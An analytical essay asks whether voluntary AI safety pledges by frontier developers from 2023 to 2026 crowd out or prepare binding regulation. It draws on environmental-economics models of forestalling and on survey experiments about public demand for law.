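# Do voluntary AI pledges crowd out regulation?

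## What it means for a pledge to crowd out a law

Since July 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have publicly made a series of safety promises to governments. They have said they will test models before release, publish the results and, most recently, let outside auditors examine their internal controls. Few of these promises are legally binding. Critics think they take the place of regulation, while defenders think they prepare for it. Both sides can cite the same events as evidence because they disagree about what legislators would have done without the promises, which no one can observe.

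### Pledges, laws and what lies between

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company about its own conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as a promise. A consumer-protection agency may still be able to punish a company for deceiving its customers about safety, but it would be punishing the deception rather than the broken pledge. The first big AI example dates from July 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both described a later accord, of September 2026, in terms that fit this definition. Trump called it "morally binding", and Johnson called its commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*,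 2026).

Binding regulation means rules with the force of law, where a public body or court can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds key limitations in that duty.

A technical standard describes how to do something, such as measure a risk or document a test. A company is committed to following one only if it promises to, or if a law or contract requires it. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards of that kind.

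A code of practice attached to a law resembles a pledge in that companies choose whether to sign it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is an example, but the duties behind it come from the AI Act and apply even to companies that refuse to sign. Following the code is one accepted way to show compliance.

Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI is a pledge despite its name. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) presents measures that organizations "are encouraged to apply", and the statute the code anticipated was still a bill. Writers on governance often group pledges, guidelines and standards as "soft law", which the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) defines as measures that are not directly enforceable in law but can sometimes create substantive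 obligations. That category is too broad for this question, because a standard that nobody has promised to follow gives a legislator little reason not to regulate.

### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

The list of signers for a pledge can vary by date and source. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Even more organizations adopting Canada's voluntary code of conduct* (2024) added ten signers to Canada's code, for a total of 40. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* listed the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and more names were added to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. The Élysée issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9, 2026. That day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for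 AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, without the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Other counts come from the press and from analysts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts eight companies that promised deeper access to unreleased models at the 2023 Bletchley summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts 17 signers of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) and notes that the alliance is part of CAICT, a state research institute. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names four of the New Delhi signers. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI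 development*, name the six companies behind the September 2026 accord. For the August 2026 framework, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, names companies that attended the White House meeting, but attendance is weaker evidence of commitment than a signature.

| Date | Pledge | Who signed | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September | US White House (Biden) |
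| September 2023 | Canadian code of conduct | 40 organizations by November 2024 | Government of Canada |
| November 2023 | Bletchley agreement on access to models | Eight companies | UK government |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies at first, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | UK government and South Korea |
| December 2024 | Chinese safety commitments | 17 companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent | China AI Industry Alliance |
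| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Sarvam AI and others | Government of India |
| August 2026 | Framework for government review of frontier models | At the meeting: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | US White House (Trump) |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | US White House (Trump) |
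| November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine or ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | French presidency |

### The two arguments

The case against pledges is often called the ossification argument, after the way a shallow standard can harden in place. It has four premises.

1. Firms have a motive to pledge in order to avoid law. A promise costs less than a rule with penalties, so a company that expects the rule gains if the promise keeps it away.
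2. Pledges lower the demand for law. Legislators and voters who believe that companies have the problem in hand press less hard for a statute.
3. The standard left in place is low and hard to raise. Its content falls to what the least willing signer will accept, and every stricter proposal then looks extreme beside it.
4. Pledges give cover to conduct that would otherwise draw regulation. A company under suspicion can point to its signature.

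If these hold, regulation ends up weaker, later or absent.

An early version of the crowding-out argument appeared three weeks after the first White House pledges. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), a policy executive at Mozilla, called the pledges a "handshake agreement" that companies would probably break. She based this on decades of experience with internet companies but didn't name a case. Her criticism is mostly about companies breaking their promises, which they can do without displacing any law.

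There is some early support for the third premise. Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the 2023 signers already planned to test their models before release, and Rugaber and colleagues report the same of some steps in the 2026 accord. This evidence shows that the standard is shallow, but not whether it is hard to raise.

A British example gives some support to the fourth premise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of four major developers had not yet given the pre-release access they agreed to at Bletchley. When the magazine asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". One answer from a press office is thin evidence, but it fits the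 pattern critics have in mind, in which a government responds to a question about an unmet pledge by pointing to a new one.

Defenders of pledges hold that they prepare law, and their case runs through the same four points.

1. Governments have a motive to seek pledges on the way to law. A promise needs no votes, and officials can get one while a bill is still in draft.
2. Pledges raise the demand for law. They put a danger on the public record, and a broken promise shows why promises were not enough.
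3. The standard left in place is something to build on. Companies try out practices, regulators learn which ones work, and drafters turn the tested wording into statute, a step known as codification.
4. Pledges expose conduct. Once a company has published what it will do, outsiders have a yardstick to hold against it.

If these hold, regulation arrives sooner, or stronger, or better made than it would have been.

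In September 2023 the White House called the pledges an "important bridge to government action". In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Both men were expressing hopes on the day the deal was announced. In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

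The two arguments conflict less often than one might expect. Firms may sign pledges to avoid a law while governments request them in order to get one, so both first premises can be true. A shallow standard can still supply useful wording. Whether a pledge protects a company or exposes it probably depends on whether anyone checks compliance. The arguments directly contradict each other only on the second premise, which concerns the demand for law. Motive gets much of the attention but matters less than it seems to, because a sincere pledge can make legislators complacent and a cynical one may not.

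### A comparison with what did not happen

A pledge crowds out regulation when it makes regulation weaker or later than it would otherwise have been, or prevents it altogether. Researchers can observe only what happened after the pledge was made, so they have to infer what would have happened without it.

Under this definition, a law that copies a pledge word for word may still be a case of crowding out, if legislators would otherwise have written a stricter one. The effect can also differ between legislatures. A pledge made in Washington could stall a bill in Congress and supply the text for a statute in California. Crowding out describes what a pledge caused, whether or not the result is good, so someone who thinks the missing law would have been a bad one can agree that it was crowded out and welcome that.

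A stalled legislature can lead to both a pledge and the absence of a law, so finding the two together does not show that the pledge crowded out the law. An administration that cannot pass a bill, or does not want one, asks for promises because they need no votes, and no law follows because the legislature is still stuck. The September 2026 accord fits this pattern. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation that the president "continues to oppose" while Congress remains at an impasse. His opposition came before the accord, so the accord cannot be its original cause. The accord might still have made members of Congress more comfortable with inaction, but the absence of a law cannot establish that.

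The absence of a law is weak evidence that a pledge crowded one out if the legislature was unlikely to pass one anyway. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pledge either halves the chance of a law or has no effect, and that an observer considers the two equally likely. If the legislature had an 80 percent chance of passing a law without a pledge, the chance of seeing no law is 60 percent with crowding out and 20 percent without it. An observer who sees no law should then raise their confidence in crowding out from 50 to 75 percent. If the legislature had only a 20 percent chance without a pledge, the chance of seeing no law is 90 percent with crowding out and 80 percent without it, so the observer's confidence should rise only to about 53 percent.

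It is equally unsafe to infer that a pledge led to a law because the law came after it. Anna Jobin, a researcher quoted by Tech Monitor, points out that soft law comes before hard law for new technologies because it "can be accomplished much faster". Pledges would therefore tend to precede laws even if they had no influence on them. A frightening incident can also prompt companies to make pledges and legislators to act around the same time. Even a pledge that delayed the law would then seem to have led to it.

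### Four relations between a pledge and a law

Technology Liberation Front's *AI governance on the ground vs on the books* (2022) describes soft law as a complement to formal law, sometimes a substitute for it, and in the United States something of a gap-filler. A pledge can be a substitute for a law, a stepping stone to one, a stopgap until one exists, or unrelated to it. Distinguishing these four relations helps in testing claims about pledges.

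A pledge is a substitute for a law when the law, or a stricter one, would have passed without the pledge. Strong evidence would be a bill that had the votes before the pledge and lost them afterward, with legislators on record giving the pledge as their reason. Lobbying letters that offer a promise in exchange for dropping a bill would be even stronger evidence, but they seldom surface. If support for regulation falls where companies pledged and holds steady in a similar place where they did not, a general loss of interest is unlikely to explain the drop. Timing is weaker evidence, but the ossification argument does predict that firms will sign pledges when a bill advances and let them lapse when it dies.

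With a stepping stone, the pledge brings the law forward or makes it stronger. Shared wording is the obvious trace, and it is easy to overrate, because drafters who would have written the law anyway will borrow whatever text is at hand. Better signs are companies that drop their opposition because they already comply, or committee records in which officials rely on what the pledge taught them. Even then something else may supply the force. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, follows NIST's cybersecurity framework from voluntary guidance in 2014 to a requirement for federal agencies in 2017, and credits the White House's control over agency budgets for the change. (The framework was a standard and not a pledge, but the mechanism carries over.)

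A pledge is a stopgap if it fills the time until a law arrives without affecting when the law arrives. In that case, a bill should already be in motion when the companies sign, its pace should not change afterward, and the pledge should end when the law begins. The 2023 signers said their commitments would last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", in the words the White House published. Insurance Portal's *Canadian artificial intelligence code of conduct is voluntary says minister* reports that Canadian officials likewise called their code a "critical bridge" to the country's proposed AI statute. Such intentions are easy to state, so the timetable is the better test. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament at the prime minister's request. The code did not cause that, though it may have made the bill less urgent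 during the fifteen months before. A stopgap can turn into a substitute in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

Some pledges have no bearing on a law. The signs are that the pledge covers a different subject, the legislative record doesn't mention it, and the law's progress follows elections or incidents instead. The New Delhi commitments may be an example. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), companies promised to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in underrepresented languages. It is hard to see either promise displacing a law on dangerous models. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that risks from child safety to loss of control were discussed informally and left out of the official outcome. If governments would otherwise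 have used the summit to start on binding rules for those risks, the commitments displaced that work even though they covered other subjects. Showing this would require evidence that some government had such rules ready to propose.

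## Why firms would regulate themselves to avoid a law

In 1995, German industry associations pledged voluntary cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, and the government then shelved an energy tax. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) attributes the German energy sector's agreements to the threat of a carbon tax. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for such agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans to tax carbon dioxide.

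Self-regulation meant to prevent a stricter law is called forestalling. Most of the theory about it comes from environmental economists, who began modeling it in the 1990s as governments signed hundreds of agreements with polluters. None of their models is about AI, but they show when the first premise of the ossification argument holds and when forestalling a law leaves the public worse off.

### Just enough to stop a campaign

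*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that pollute and consumers who want less pollution. The firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to enter politics, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby over the law; otherwise, the voluntary restraint stands. The firms keep consumers out of politics by cutting pollution enough that a law would add little, much as a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

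Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. That supports the claim that firms respond to the threat, but it doesn't show that their response stopped any particular law from passing.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a strict law is worth 100 to the public and costs firms 80. A campaign for the law costs the public 40 and succeeds with probability p. Firms can voluntarily deliver benefits worth v beyond their existing practice. If the campaign succeeds, the law's 100 replaces v, and if it fails, the public keeps v. The campaign is therefore worth p(100 − v) on average, and the public drops it once p(100 − v) ≤ 40.

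If the campaign is certain to succeed, firms have to deliver 60 to stop it. At even odds, they have to deliver only 20. At p = 0.4, they don't have to deliver anything, because 0.4 × 100 only just covers the cost of campaigning.

Now suppose that delivering v costs firms 0.008v², so that the first improvements are cheap and later ones get steadily more expensive. (At v = 100 this comes to 80, the cost of the law.)

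| Chance the campaign succeeds | Firms deliver | Firms' expected cost, no pledge | Firms' cost with pledge | Public's net gain, no pledge | Public's gain with pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 80 | 28.8 | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 50 | 64 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 3.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firms save 51.2 by pledging when the law is certain to pass and 36.8 when it has a 50% chance. Cutting the chance from 100% to 50% halves the expected cost of the law but divides the cost of the pledge by nine. If a company can make the law less likely by lobbying, a much cheaper pledge is therefore enough to avoid it.

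The last two columns would surprise critics of pledges, because the pledge crowds out the law without leaving the public worse off. When the campaign is certain to win, the public gets a law worth 100 but spends 40 campaigning for it, which leaves 60, the same as it gets from the pledge at no cost. At even odds the public does better with the pledge, because it gets 20 for sure instead of a gamble worth 10 on average. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once they count the costs of influencing policy.

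With the costs in this example, the benefit to the public minus the cost to firms peaks at v = 62.5, so the strict law goes further than is best for the public and firms combined. This makes the pledge look better for society as a whole, but the result for the public alone doesn't depend on it. That result depends on firms keeping the pledge, the public seeing what it delivers, and the people the law would protect being able to campaign.

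### Who makes the offer

In the example, firms act alone and the public can only accept or fight. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) instead models a regulator bargaining with a firm or a trade association over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature imposes a law with a fixed probability. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. The likelier the law, the more pollution the firm generally agrees to cut. If the law is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

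When firms bargain over a pledge, the same threat of a law can produce a shallow pledge or a deep one, depending on who has more bargaining power. At even odds, firms in the worked example expect the law to cost them 40, so they would sign any agreement that costs less than that, up to a v of about 71. Acting alone, they delivered a v of 20. They would agree to the socially best level of 62.5 once the law has about a 39 percent chance of passing. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

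Governments asked for most of the main AI pledges, so the pledges are closer to bargains than to unilateral restraint. But the companies had often acted before the talks, as with the testing that the 2023 signers already planned. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) study this sequence in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. In their setup, a firm first cuts some pollution on its own. A regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if that fails, works to get a law through the legislature. The harder the regulator works, the more likely the law is to pass.

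In this model, early self-regulation weakens the regulator's bargaining position. Because some of the problem is already solved, the regulator has less to gain from a law and would put less effort into passing one. The firm knows this, so it can hold out for an easier agreement. The final agreement requires less than it would have if the firm had done nothing first, and society is worse off. If the regulator can't negotiate and can only pursue a law, early self-regulation is good for society, because the public still benefits from the firm's early steps if the law fails. The harm also disappears if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than whether it passes.

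For AI, this suggests that the testing companies already do could weaken a later pledge if that testing makes officials less willing to fight for a law. Finding out whether officials did become less willing in 2023 would take evidence from outside the model.

Fleckinger and Glachant assume, as most of this literature does, that the regulator wants what is best for society. Hansen (1997) warns that when this assumption fails, voluntary agreements can reduce social welfare. Giving the legislature a veto lowers that risk but doesn't remove it. This matters for the September 2026 accord because the president who obtained it also opposed federal legislation. A negotiator who doesn't want a law can't credibly threaten one, so any pressure on the companies would have to come from Congress acting against the president's wishes, from the states or from abroad.

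The government has a commitment problem too. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, which compares the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, notes that firms are unlikely to make voluntary efforts if later rule changes could destroy the benefits. A president can't promise that California won't pass its own AI law. Companies should therefore offer less in a federal pledge than they would if it also protected them from state laws.

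### If firms do not keep the pledge

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considers voluntary agreements that no court can enforce. A regulator and a polluter first negotiate a level of pollution reduction. If they can't agree, or if the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator asks Congress for a law. The polluter then offers campaign contributions to a key legislator, who weighs them against the public's welfare and passes a weaker law than the regulator wanted.

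If the polluter is certain to keep its word, an agreement always beats the law, because the law costs the polluter twice, once in compliance and once in lobbying. With the cost curve from the worked example and a legislator who gives contributions and public welfare equal weight, Congress passes a law that delivers about 31. The firms pay 7.8 to comply and another 7.8 in contributions. To avoid that total of 15.6, they would accept an agreement that delivers up to about 44.

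Without enforcement, the polluter keeps its promise only if doing so costs less than the law that would follow a breach. That law comes later, so its cost counts for less. Suppose it counts for half, which is roughly the weight a company that discounts at 20 percent a year gives a cost four years away. The firms will then spend at most 7.8 on keeping the promise, which delivers about 31, no more than the weakened law would. If that cost counts for only a quarter, they will deliver about 22.

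Glachant shows that under these conditions the polluter will sign any agreement, however strict. It signs a lenient one because complying costs less than the law would, and a strict one to delay the law, without complying. Signatures, even many of them, are therefore not evidence that firms intend to comply.

In this model, lobbying has two opposite effects on the value of an agreement. A legislature that gives in easily to lobbyists passes weak laws, so an agreement can more easily improve on them. But the threat of a weak law also gives firms little reason to keep their promises. In the cases that Glachant works through, agreements improve most on legislation when Congress is moderately open to lobbying.

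AI companies probably discount the future more heavily than most polluters do. A developer that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry has little reason to fear a law four years away. The delays in giving the access promised at Bletchley are consistent with this.

Companies can also withdraw a pledge openly, which reduces how much they need to deliver even if they never cheat. The worked example assumed that the public keeps v when its campaign fails. If firms can cancel the pledge as soon as a campaign starts, the public instead compares v with the value of campaigning from scratch, which is 10 at even odds. Firms then need to deliver only 10 instead of 20, which leaves the public no better off than without the pledge. AI companies can generally revise their own safety policies, so this version seems closer to their situation.

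### If the public cannot see, or cannot campaign

Suppose a campaign would certainly succeed, but firms make a pledge that the public believes is worth 60 and is really worth 20. The public drops its campaign and gets 20 instead of the 60 it expected. Too much distrust also does harm. If people can't tell a good pledge from an empty one, they may campaign against both, and firms then gain nothing by making a good one.

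Pollution is easier to check than AI safety. Federal law has required American factories to report their toxic releases since the 1980s. Much of what a frontier developer promises happens inside the company, on models that nobody outside can use. Outsiders may be unable to tell how hard the developer looked for a dangerous capability, or whether it would have run a test without the pledge, so they can easily mistake existing practice for a concession.

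The outside audits in the 2026 accord could make it harder for companies to stop a stricter law with an empty promise, provided that the auditors can publish what they find. A law that only required disclosure could do the same, while leaving companies free to choose their own safety measures. A weak law may therefore make a pledge more valuable to the public, so pledges and laws aren't always alternatives.

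The ability to campaign matters even more. Suppose half the law's value of 100 would go to people who can organize, and half to people who can't. The organized half would still pay 40 for a campaign that is certain to succeed, leaving them a net gain of 10. Firms can prevent the campaign by giving that half 10 and everyone else nothing. The organized half is then no worse off than under the law, but the others lose the 50 they would have received from it without paying for the campaign.

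Many of the people at risk from AI are in that second position, including people in other countries, people too young to vote and anyone who would be hurt by a catastrophe that seems remote today. If the model is right, companies have reason to focus on harms to groups that are already organized, such as parents or artists, and to do less about rare disasters. This is only a prediction, and it is less certain because advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute campaign about those disasters.

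If nobody can campaign for a law, firms have no reason to give the public anything. But a pledge made in that situation doesn't displace a law either, because none would have passed. A pledge is most clearly harmful when it prevents a law that some people could have won and that would also have protected many others.

### A regulator who waits

The models so far fix the order and timing of moves. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015), a firm and a regulator can act at any moment. The firm can permanently regulate itself, or the regulator can impose a rule. Both prefer self-regulation to a rule, because a rule brings paperwork for the firm and administrative costs for the regulator, but the firm would most like to do nothing.

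This leads to a waiting game. The regulator would wait if it were sure the firm would soon regulate itself, but the firm would do nothing if it were sure the regulator would wait. In the only equilibrium, each side acts at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

Egorov and Harstad give formulas for those rates. As an invented example, suppose self-regulation is worth 100 a year to the regulator and costs the firm 60 a year, a rule costs each of them another 20 a year, and both discount the future at 5 percent. The formulas then give an average wait of nearly three years before anyone acts and a 43 percent chance that the regulator moves first. If the regulator's administrative cost doubles to 40, the average wait rises to about four and a half years, and the regulator's chance of moving first rises to 67 percent. The regulator is more likely to end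 up imposing a rule when regulation is more expensive for it, because high costs make it willing to wait even when the firm is unlikely to act, and the firm takes advantage of that by delaying.

The delay cancels the regulator's whole gain from self-regulation, so the regulator would have done equally well by imposing a rule on the first day. The firm gains, but people who want the problem fixed lose because they wait longer and get none of the administrative savings. The published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) concludes that when a regulator is active, activism and self-regulation together benefit firms and harm activists.

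This result is much less favorable to pledges than the worked example, mostly because a different party pays to get the law. In the worked example, the public pays for its own campaign, so it benefits when it doesn't need one. Here the regulator bears the cost of regulating, so the saving doesn't go to the people the law would protect. This second model is the better guide if an AI law would pass largely through the work of officials, with little public campaigning.

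In the full model, activists can start a boycott. When a regulator is present, a boycott makes the regulator act sooner but doesn't make the firm regulate itself any faster. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Nestlé, which activists boycotted for years over its marketing of infant formula. The company took no credible voluntary action, and governments eventually stepped in. In a later article for general readers, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), they expect regulators to settle most disputes in concentrated industries, where customers have few alternatives. It's not obvious whether AI is such an industry, because few companies train frontier models but a user can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes.

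### Firms that let others pay

When firms prevent a law by regulating themselves, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing. Each firm would therefore prefer to leave the effort to the others. Dawson and Segerson illustrate this with two identical factories that emit 10 units of pollution each. A regulator wants total emissions down to 16 and will impose a tax if the factories don't get there voluntarily. With the tax, each would earn 64. If both cut emissions to 8, each earns 96. But if only one cuts, to 6, it earns 84 while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns 100.

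Each factory does better by staying out if the other takes part. If the other stays out, it does better by taking part, because it then earns 84 instead of the 64 it would earn under the tax. So one factory does all the work and the other free rides. The industry still meets its target and avoids the tax, but at a higher total cost than if both had shared the work. When the target is stricter, at 12 units, a factory that takes part alone earns only 36, the same as under the tax, so it no longer has a reason to take part and the agreement may collapse. Free riding is therefore a bigger obstacle to deep pledges than to shallow ones.

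In this example, one factory can make up for another's pollution by cutting more of its own, but an AI developer that tests its models thoroughly does little to make a rival's untested model safer. Legislators who are worried about the most dangerous model will want every developer to take part, so a single holdout can keep the pledge from preventing a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* likewise reports experiments in which pledges had the strongest effects on demand for regulation when every company in an industry joined.

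That gives a reluctant company a lot of bargaining power. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000) finds that when several firms negotiate with a regulator, the firm with the most aggressive attitude toward environmental control essentially determines the outcome. The frontier AI industry's small size helps, because the six signers of the September 2026 accord can watch each other more easily than six hundred could. But no Chinese developer signed it, and the accord can't stop other companies from building frontier models later.

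Free riding can also lead a company that has made a pledge to support regulation. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by the economists Thomas Lyon and David Salant in which activists pressure individual firms into regulating themselves. A firm that has already paid to cut its emissions wants its competitors to pay too, so it switches from opposing a law to lobbying for one.

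## Whether pledges make people want regulation less

The forestalling models rely on the assumption that a good enough pledge makes people stop campaigning for a law. This psychological assumption is also the second premise of the ossification argument. Researchers can test it with a survey experiment, telling randomly chosen people about a pledge and then asking how much they want a law. The main experiments are about environmental pledges.

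### Half an industry or all of it

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, first published in 2018, reports the largest set of tests. For the paper, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University surveyed 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. They also surveyed 1,708 members of the general public and two samples of American government officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016.

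Participants first said whether the government should impose a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food. They then imagined that companies had acted on their own, and answered the question again. The researchers randomly varied the breadth of the voluntary effort (all companies or only half) and its depth. Food companies, for example, might use at least 70 percent recycled plastic, or only 30 percent. Other questions dealt with bluefin tuna, insecticides that harm bees, genetically modified food, wind turbines and fuel efficiency. Some of the shallow pledges offered very little, such as the carmakers' pledge of 40 miles per gallon, which was close to the standard they already faced, when the proposed law would have required 60.

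The table shows the change in support for the strict rule, with support measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant answered questions on three issues, and the ranges cover the results for the first, second and third issues.

| Group | All companies, deep pledge | All companies, shallow pledge | Half of companies, deep pledge | Half of companies, shallow pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
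| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials (2015) | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

The general public also wanted regulation less after reading about a pledge, and a pledge by the whole industry had more effect than a pledge by half of it. But members of the public did not distinguish between deep and shallow pledges.

This suggests that firms can head off regulation with less effort than the forestalling models imply, because the public reacts to a shallow pledge much as it would to a deep one. Malhotra (2019), describing the study for general readers, concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". In the team's simulations, supporters of regulation dominate in 68 percent of cases when companies do nothing, in 16 percent when all companies make a shallow effort and in 4 percent when all make a deep one. Companies therefore get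 most of the political benefit from the shallow effort, though the exact percentages depend on how the simulations turn opinions into political outcomes.

In the second sample of officials, raising participation in a pledge from 95 to 100 percent of an industry reduced support for regulation nearly as much as raising it from 55 to 95 percent. The officials considered participation levels of 50, 55, 75, 95 or 100 percent. Their support fell by 4 to 6 points at 75 percent, 8 points at 95 percent, and 13 or 14 points at 100 percent.

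The 2017 working-paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. The published version makes the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all of them did. The weaker claim fits the officials' answers better. It is also preferable because each participant considered both a pledge by all companies and one by half of them, and the comparison often weakened the partial pledge's effect. When Audubon supporters read about the full pledge first, the partial one had almost no effect. If we count only the first pledge that each person read about, on the first issue, a partial pledge lowered support for regulation by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters and by 4 among officials. These figures are noisier because they rest on fewer answers. But voters usually hear about one pledge at a time, so these figures may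 be the better guide to what happens when only some companies sign.

The design also made depth hard to judge, because no participant saw both a deep and a shallow version of the same pledge. A shopper who reads a pledge of 30 percent recycled content may not know that most companies used less than 10 percent. Breadth still mattered more than depth in the first-pledge figures, though by a smaller margin for Audubon supporters and officials. The depth of AI pledges is hard to judge for the same reason.

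Malhotra and colleagues ran two further experiments in 2018, each on about 2,000 people, in which some participants answered the question only once. The effects were about the same, which suggests that people didn't change their answers only because the survey asked the same question twice. A bigger limitation is that participants had to assume the companies really took the steps. They heard from no critics, and no company broke its promise.

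### When an announcement raises support

Corporate action can also make people want a law more. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They tested whether people lose interest in a law because they see that companies are already handling the problem, or whether the companies' action alerts them to a problem that needs a law. They found that an announced change in corporate practice can raise support for legislation, but that the effect depends on a person's political orientation.

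The main difference from the Stanford experiments is the law that participants judged. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted. In the Stanford experiments, the law went well beyond the pledge or took a different approach. For example, food companies offered to label genetically modified food, and participants then said whether the government should ban such food.

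Both results can be right. Someone who hears that a large restaurant chain has switched to cage-free eggs learns that the switch is possible and probably affordable. They may also think it unfair that other chains can keep buying cheaper eggs. These are reasons to support a law that makes everyone switch, but not strong reasons to ban selling eggs, and the chain's good behavior might make a ban seem excessive.

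A formula from Kolcava (2022), *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, helps to show where the two studies differ. Kolcava writes the demand for additional regulation as R(P(L), M(L)), where L is how much people think companies already do, P is how much good they expect further regulation to do, and M is how much they expect further improvement to cost. Demand R rises with P and falls with M. When people think companies do more, they see less left for regulation to fix, so P falls. They also assume that companies have already made the cheap improvements, so M rises. Both changes reduce demand for a law. For demand to rise, as in Dana and Nadler's studies, the announcement has to change another belief. It could persuade people that the practice costs less than they thought, which would lower M, or that the problem is worse, which would raise P.

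For AI, this suggests that a pledge to test models before release could raise support for a law that requires testing and lower support for a stricter law, such as one that requires a license to train the largest models. If both happened, the most likely law would be one that copied the pledge. That can still be crowding out, if it took the place of a stricter law.

### Audits and accusations

Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer studied Swiss public opinion and found, as the title of their 2021 article puts it, that *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*. Their work was part of a project in NRP 73, a Swiss national research program on the sustainable economy. According to the project's summary, *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, the effect has two conditions. Companies have to commit to external audits and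 keep cooperating with one another. The second condition resembles the Stanford finding about breadth.

The first condition means that improving a pledge can increase crowding out. If American voters react as the Swiss did, the outside audits in the September 2026 accord will make it harder to fake and also more effective at reducing demand for a law. That isn't necessarily bad for the public.

NRP 73 (2021) reports that Swiss respondents were also willing to give policymakers substantial powers over voluntary programs, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation. Such a trigger would bring in a law if companies missed their targets. None of the experiments described here tests whether a pledge with a trigger reduces demand for an immediate law more than a pledge without one.

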